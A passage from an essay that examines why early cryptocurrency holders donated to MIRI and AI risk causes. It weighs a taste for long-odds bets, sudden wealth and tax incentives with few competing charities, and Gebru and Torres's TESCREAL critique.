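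There is much less evidence that shared ideas influenced the other donors. Thousands of engineers have jobs that involve thinking about attackers and irreversible mistakes, but hardly any gave to MIRI.

### People who take long odds seriously

A third explanation is character. Buying bitcoin in 2011 and giving money to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2013 both meant acting on arguments that most people found silly. Perhaps people who did one were more likely to do the other.

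Scott Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018) makes the link explicit. He quotes advice that a blogger called Moldbug gave when bitcoin cost about 90 cents: buy ten, because they would make you rich if it succeeded. By the time Alexander was writing, ten coins were worth $116,000. A buyer who paid $10 and expected that result would have needed only a tiny chance of success to break even:

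$10 ÷ $116,000 = about 1 in 11,600

Alexander compares this to arguments for working on AI risk, in which the size of humanity's future outweighs the small chance that anyone's effort will help. He thinks his community is unusually fond of such arguments. They fail nearly every time, but one success can make up for all the failures, and he cites Bitcoin as that success.

In Alexander's survey of his blog's readers, 9% had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017. Among those who had come to the blog from LessWrong, 15% had made more than $1,000 and 3% had made more than $100,000. Alexander himself missed the six-figure gain. He had agreed with the case for buying but gave up when the instructions looked like a lot of work. In 2016 he told his father to invest in Ethereum but bought none himself, and his father's money grew a hundredfold.

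So being open to the argument was clearly not enough. Alexander gives his community a C and himself an F.

A 15% success rate still looks high next to the general public's. *Deciphering Americans' Views on Cryptocurrencies* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) reports ownership of around 5% in a New York Fed survey of 1,146 people in May 2018, and owning a coin is much easier than making $1,000 from it. A fairer comparison would be with programmers who had never heard of LessWrong, since they also had the skills to buy bitcoin early and may have done just as well.

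A few large gifts made up most of MIRI's coin income, so the 97% matter less than they seem to in explaining who funded it. In a community of 2,000 people, 3% is 60 people with gains above $100,000, and a handful of them could give a small charity more than it had ever raised. A larger problem is that the survey measures how many LessWrong readers got rich from coins, while explaining the gifts requires knowing how many of the people who got rich from coins cared about AI risk. That second share could be close to zero even if every reader had bought bitcoin, because most coin holders had never visited the site.

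Bitcoin's success is also weak evidence for this way of thinking. A person who put $10 into every scheme with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a fortune would have bought many worthless things, and nobody in 2011 could have known to pick only Bitcoin. Some early holders were very good at judging strange arguments and others were lucky, but their gains don't show which were which.

Pine's giving suggests that a willingness to fund unusual causes doesn't by itself lead a donor to support AI risk work. Pine, an early bitcoin holder who kept their coins until 2017, funded psychedelic therapy and research on aging but passed over MIRI's application. A donor this open to unusual causes might give the case for AI risk a fair hearing, which most philanthropists in 2013 wouldn't have done, but something else has to persuade them.

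The explanation also fits buyers better than founders. Besides accepting somebody's argument about a coin, McCaleb and Buterin built exchanges and networks, which took technical skill and years of work.

### New money and few rival charities

The simplest explanation is that these donors suddenly had far more money than they needed. Pine gave this as a reason, and Buterin, then 23, may have thought the same. Founders who become rich in a few years have seldom promised their money to a family foundation or an old university, so a small organization with an unusual mission has a better chance of getting their attention. This last point is an inference.

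American tax law then made coins especially attractive to donate, and few charities were asking for them. MIRI was accepting them by 2013. By contrast, Scoop's *Bitcoin millionaire creates fund to give 86 mil to charity* reports that the psychedelic research group MAPS received a million dollars in bitcoin from Pine and about as much from another anonymous donor. MAPS's communications director said those two gifts far exceeded all its earlier cryptocurrency donations. Kelly quotes a statement from Pine's fund that describes the fund as "introducing many charities to Bitcoin", so many nonprofits evidently had little experience with coins even at the top of the boom.

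Wealth and tax benefits explain why people gave and why they gave coins, but they hardly explain why people chose AI risk work. Donors would have received the same tax benefit for giving to a food bank. The US tax benefit also can't explain MIRI's largest coin gift of 2017, which came from outside the United States. Nor were donors limited to charities that could handle coins, because they could give through an intermediary such as Fidelity Charitable.

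The lack of competition probably mattered most for smaller donors, who might have given bitcoin to MIRI because it was one of the few charities they liked that would take it. For a founder with millions, the more relevant fact may be how far the money went. A million dollars was a rounding error to a large hospital but could pay for months of MIRI's work. A donor who wanted to see a visible effect had good reason to prefer MIRI, although only if they already thought its work worth doing. (Pine liked neglected organizations too, and found 60 others.)

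### The critique by Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see a dangerous ideology in much of the same history. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres explains that they needed the word because the same people kept appearing in several movements. Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists.

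According to the paper summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, the hope of using technology to improve on human beings. Later movements inherited that hope along with some discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ. On this view, the hope of an AI that solves every problem and the fear of an AI that kills everyone are two sides of one belief about the future. Both make building such an AI seem like the most important thing in the world and draw money and attention away from the harm that existing systems do.

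Gebru and Torres's argument involves cryptocurrency mainly through the donors. Jaiswal lists Buterin, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried among the rich men they connect to the TESCREAL movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, labels Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute a "TESCREAL donation". A natural extension of the argument is that cryptocurrency and AI risk both appeal to people who expect technology to save the world from failed human institutions.

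McCaleb's case probably supports this reading best. Like Tallinn, he gave both to MIRI, which warned about advanced AI, and to OpenAI, which set out to build it. He later committed far more money to building AI himself. This is what one would expect if, as Gebru and Torres argue, fear of advanced AI and hope for it are not opposites.

A less ideological explanation, however, is that someone who thinks a technology is coming anyway may want careful people to build it, and may fund both warnings about it and a careful builder. This doesn't require believing that the technology will bring paradise. The strategy may be badly mistaken, and OpenAI's critics think it was.

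The label also covers people who disagree about nearly every practical question. Torres applies it both to "doomers", who think AI will probably kill everyone, and to "accelerationists", who want AI developed sooner. Torres responds that the two camps share a vision of the future and differ mainly over the odds of disaster. But those odds decide whether a person gives to MIRI, so a theory that groups Yudkowsky with his fiercest opponents can't explain why a coin holder would choose one over the other.

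It is also hard to say who counts as a member, because someone can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonize space. Gebru and Torres partly accept this. In Jaiswal's summary, they allow that not everyone who works toward such an AI holds these views, and Torres doesn't count effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals. MIRI's Canadian donor is hard to place because they supported both kinds of cause.

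Cryptocurrency users were also a mixed group. CoinDesk's *Left, Right and Center* (2018) acknowledges the long association with libertarianism but reports survey results showing more political variety than outsiders might expect. Buterin doesn't seem to see blockchains as a cure for the world's problems. An earlier 80,000 Hours interview page quotes him as saying that existing blockchains "are in many ways a joke" and describes him as candid about how little good they had done.

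An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. If eugenicists had been the first to worry about asteroid strikes, astronomers would still need to watch for asteroids. The history that Gebru and Torres trace is a good reason to check whether old prejudices survive in these communities and to ask who gets to decide what counts as a good future, but it is much less useful for explaining why one programmer gave XRP to a mathematics group in Berkeley.

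Their complaint about priorities doesn't depend on the history. Gebru recalls an acquaintance telling her that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighs everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She found this ridiculous, though Alexander defends this kind of argument. She objects that the people who believed it came to control much of the money in her field. Before 2021 the sums were small, and Tallinn's cryptocurrency funding for Faculty AI went partly to research on bias and opacity in existing systems, which are among the problems Gebru wants people to work on.
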